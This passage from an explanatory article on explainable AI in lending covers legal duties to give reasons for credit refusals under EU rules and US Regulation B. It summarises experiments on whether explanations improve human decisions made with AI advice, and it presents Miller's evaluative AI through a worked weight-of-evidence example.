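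BEUC wants official guidelines, and it wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked and to give written reasons whenever they refuse. It also wants people to be able to complain to a national authority about an unsatisfactory explanation. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that only a few member states had notified the Commission of the contact point for their national authority.

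### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower and older. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, the lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

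That interpretation describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a scoring system is used, but it doesn't require any particular method. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed. In SHAP terms, these two averages are baselines.

Suppose a lender awards 30 points for a clean payment record and 20 for low debt, and our applicant gets neither:

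| Factor | Average points, all applicants | Average points, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| payment record | 15 | 27 |
| debt | 18 | 12 |

Her biggest shortfall is debt when she is compared with the average for all applicants, but payment record when she is compared with the average for those who barely passed. The notice would list both if they were the only two factors. If there were twenty factors and room for four, the choice of average could determine whether a factor is listed.

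Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. Our lender's refusal formula multiplies late payment by high debt, so there are no separate points, and the lender needs another method. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to validate the approximation. The warning was guidance, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation.

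In one respect, the American rules require more information about how a program reached its decision than most explanation methods can provide. If a lender automatically refuses someone because of one factor, such as a bankruptcy, the official interpretation requires it to disclose that factor. So the lender whose first rule refused anyone with a past bankruptcy would have to name the bankruptcy, even if it could prove that other factors also guaranteed the refusal.

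For most consumer credit, Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, the information it used and its statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The lender doesn't have to keep the scores of actions it didn't take. The rules treat an offer of a smaller loan as a counteroffer, but they don't require the lender to disclose an offer that it considered and dropped.

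| Legal duty | Explanation | Record | Actions not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right of access | how the system used her data to reach the result | a copy of personal data the lender holds | no duty to record them, but stored scores may be accessible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the decision's main elements | none | not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 12 | none | events relevant to risk and monitoring | not mentioned |
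| US Regulation B | the principal reasons for refusal | application, information used and reasons given | no duty to disclose or record them |

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most experiments on explanations study people who make decisions with an AI system's help, such as doctors or loan reviewers, and pay much less attention to the people affected, such as applicants refused a loan. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) is an exception. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked people how fair they found automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A real applicant receives one letter, so the lender's choice of explanation method may barely affect how fair she thinks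 the refusal was, even if some methods would have misinformed her.

Explanations give people who use AI advice little or no benefit on average. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined earlier experiments and found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than people who got the AI system's predictions without explanations. The advice itself therefore seems to have produced the gain.

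In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system performed worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the system gave explanations made no statistically significant difference to this result. The tasks varied widely, so explanations may still have helped with some of them.

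An average effect near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. An explanation may persuade people to accept good advice they would have ignored and bad advice they would have caught. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from law school admission tests, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

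Doctors' results were only slightly more encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One, for example, was prone to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The explanations were pictures highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows how that changed:

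| AI model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations were pictures meant to help clinicians notice when a model was relying on the wrong thing. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Explanations recovered about 2 of those points, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

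Explanations can help people reject bad advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with a total of 731 participants, who tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and they made the suggested route easy to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake. The researchers suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

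Anyone can check a suggested route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, but a loan reviewer can't use a list of SHAP values to check whether an applicant will repay. This may explain why the fraud analysts and other participants in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study became more confident with explanations but no more accurate.

Language models produce fluent explanations that can be hard to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A developer who trains a model to write more consistent explanations might therefore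 remove one of the few signs that an answer is wrong.

People who build and study these methods have trouble judging explanations too. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners in 2026. Most found explanation methods helpful, but 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole field, but it shows that even specialists can find an explanation helpful without being able to tell whether it is good.

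### Evidence for and against each option

Miller's survey established contrastive explanation as a theme in the field. In his 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, he criticises decision-support systems that recommend one option and then explain the recommendation. The person can accept or reject it, but gets little help in considering alternatives. People may then follow the advice without engaging with it, or ignore it because they feel they have lost control.

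He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option without having to recommend one. The person can start with her own hypothesis, ask what supports it and what counts against it, then do the same for a rival hypothesis.

Suppose our applicant's file does reach a reviewer, who wonders whether she would repay. One way to produce the evidence is to calculate a weight for each fact e and hypothesis h:

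weight = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The top of the fraction is how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how common it is when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis. With invented figures for past borrowers, the reviewer might see this:

| Fact | Share of those who repaid | Share of those who didn't | Weight for "she would repay" |
|---|---|---|---|
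| late payment | 10% | 40% | −1.39 |
| high debt | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |
| short history | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| steady job | 80% | 40% | +0.69 |

The weights add up to −1.39, which counts against her. But if 90% of past borrowers repaid, the odds that she would repay were 9 to 1 before looking at her file. If the four facts are independent within each group, the weights lower those odds to 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. A reviewer who saw only the list could easily think she was more likely to default than to repay.

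The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the lender's system has always refused people with both a late payment and high debt, the lender has no outcomes for them, and the calculation fills the gap by assuming that the two facts don't interact. In the lender's own refusal formula, however, they interact completely.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using weights of evidence of this kind. They compared it with a system that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. Participants who received evidence for and against the hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI system than either comparison group. However, they were slightly more likely than people who received a recommendation to reject the system's conclusion when it was right. These results are encouraging for a proposal that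 began as an argument, but one set of experiments can't show how it would work for a loan reviewer working under time pressure.

Evaluative AI helps someone judge the merits of the options, which is different from finding out why a system chose one. For example, our applicant's steady job counts in her favour in the table, and she could fairly cite it when she asks the lender to reconsider. But the loan system has no input for employment, so her job can't have affected its refusal.
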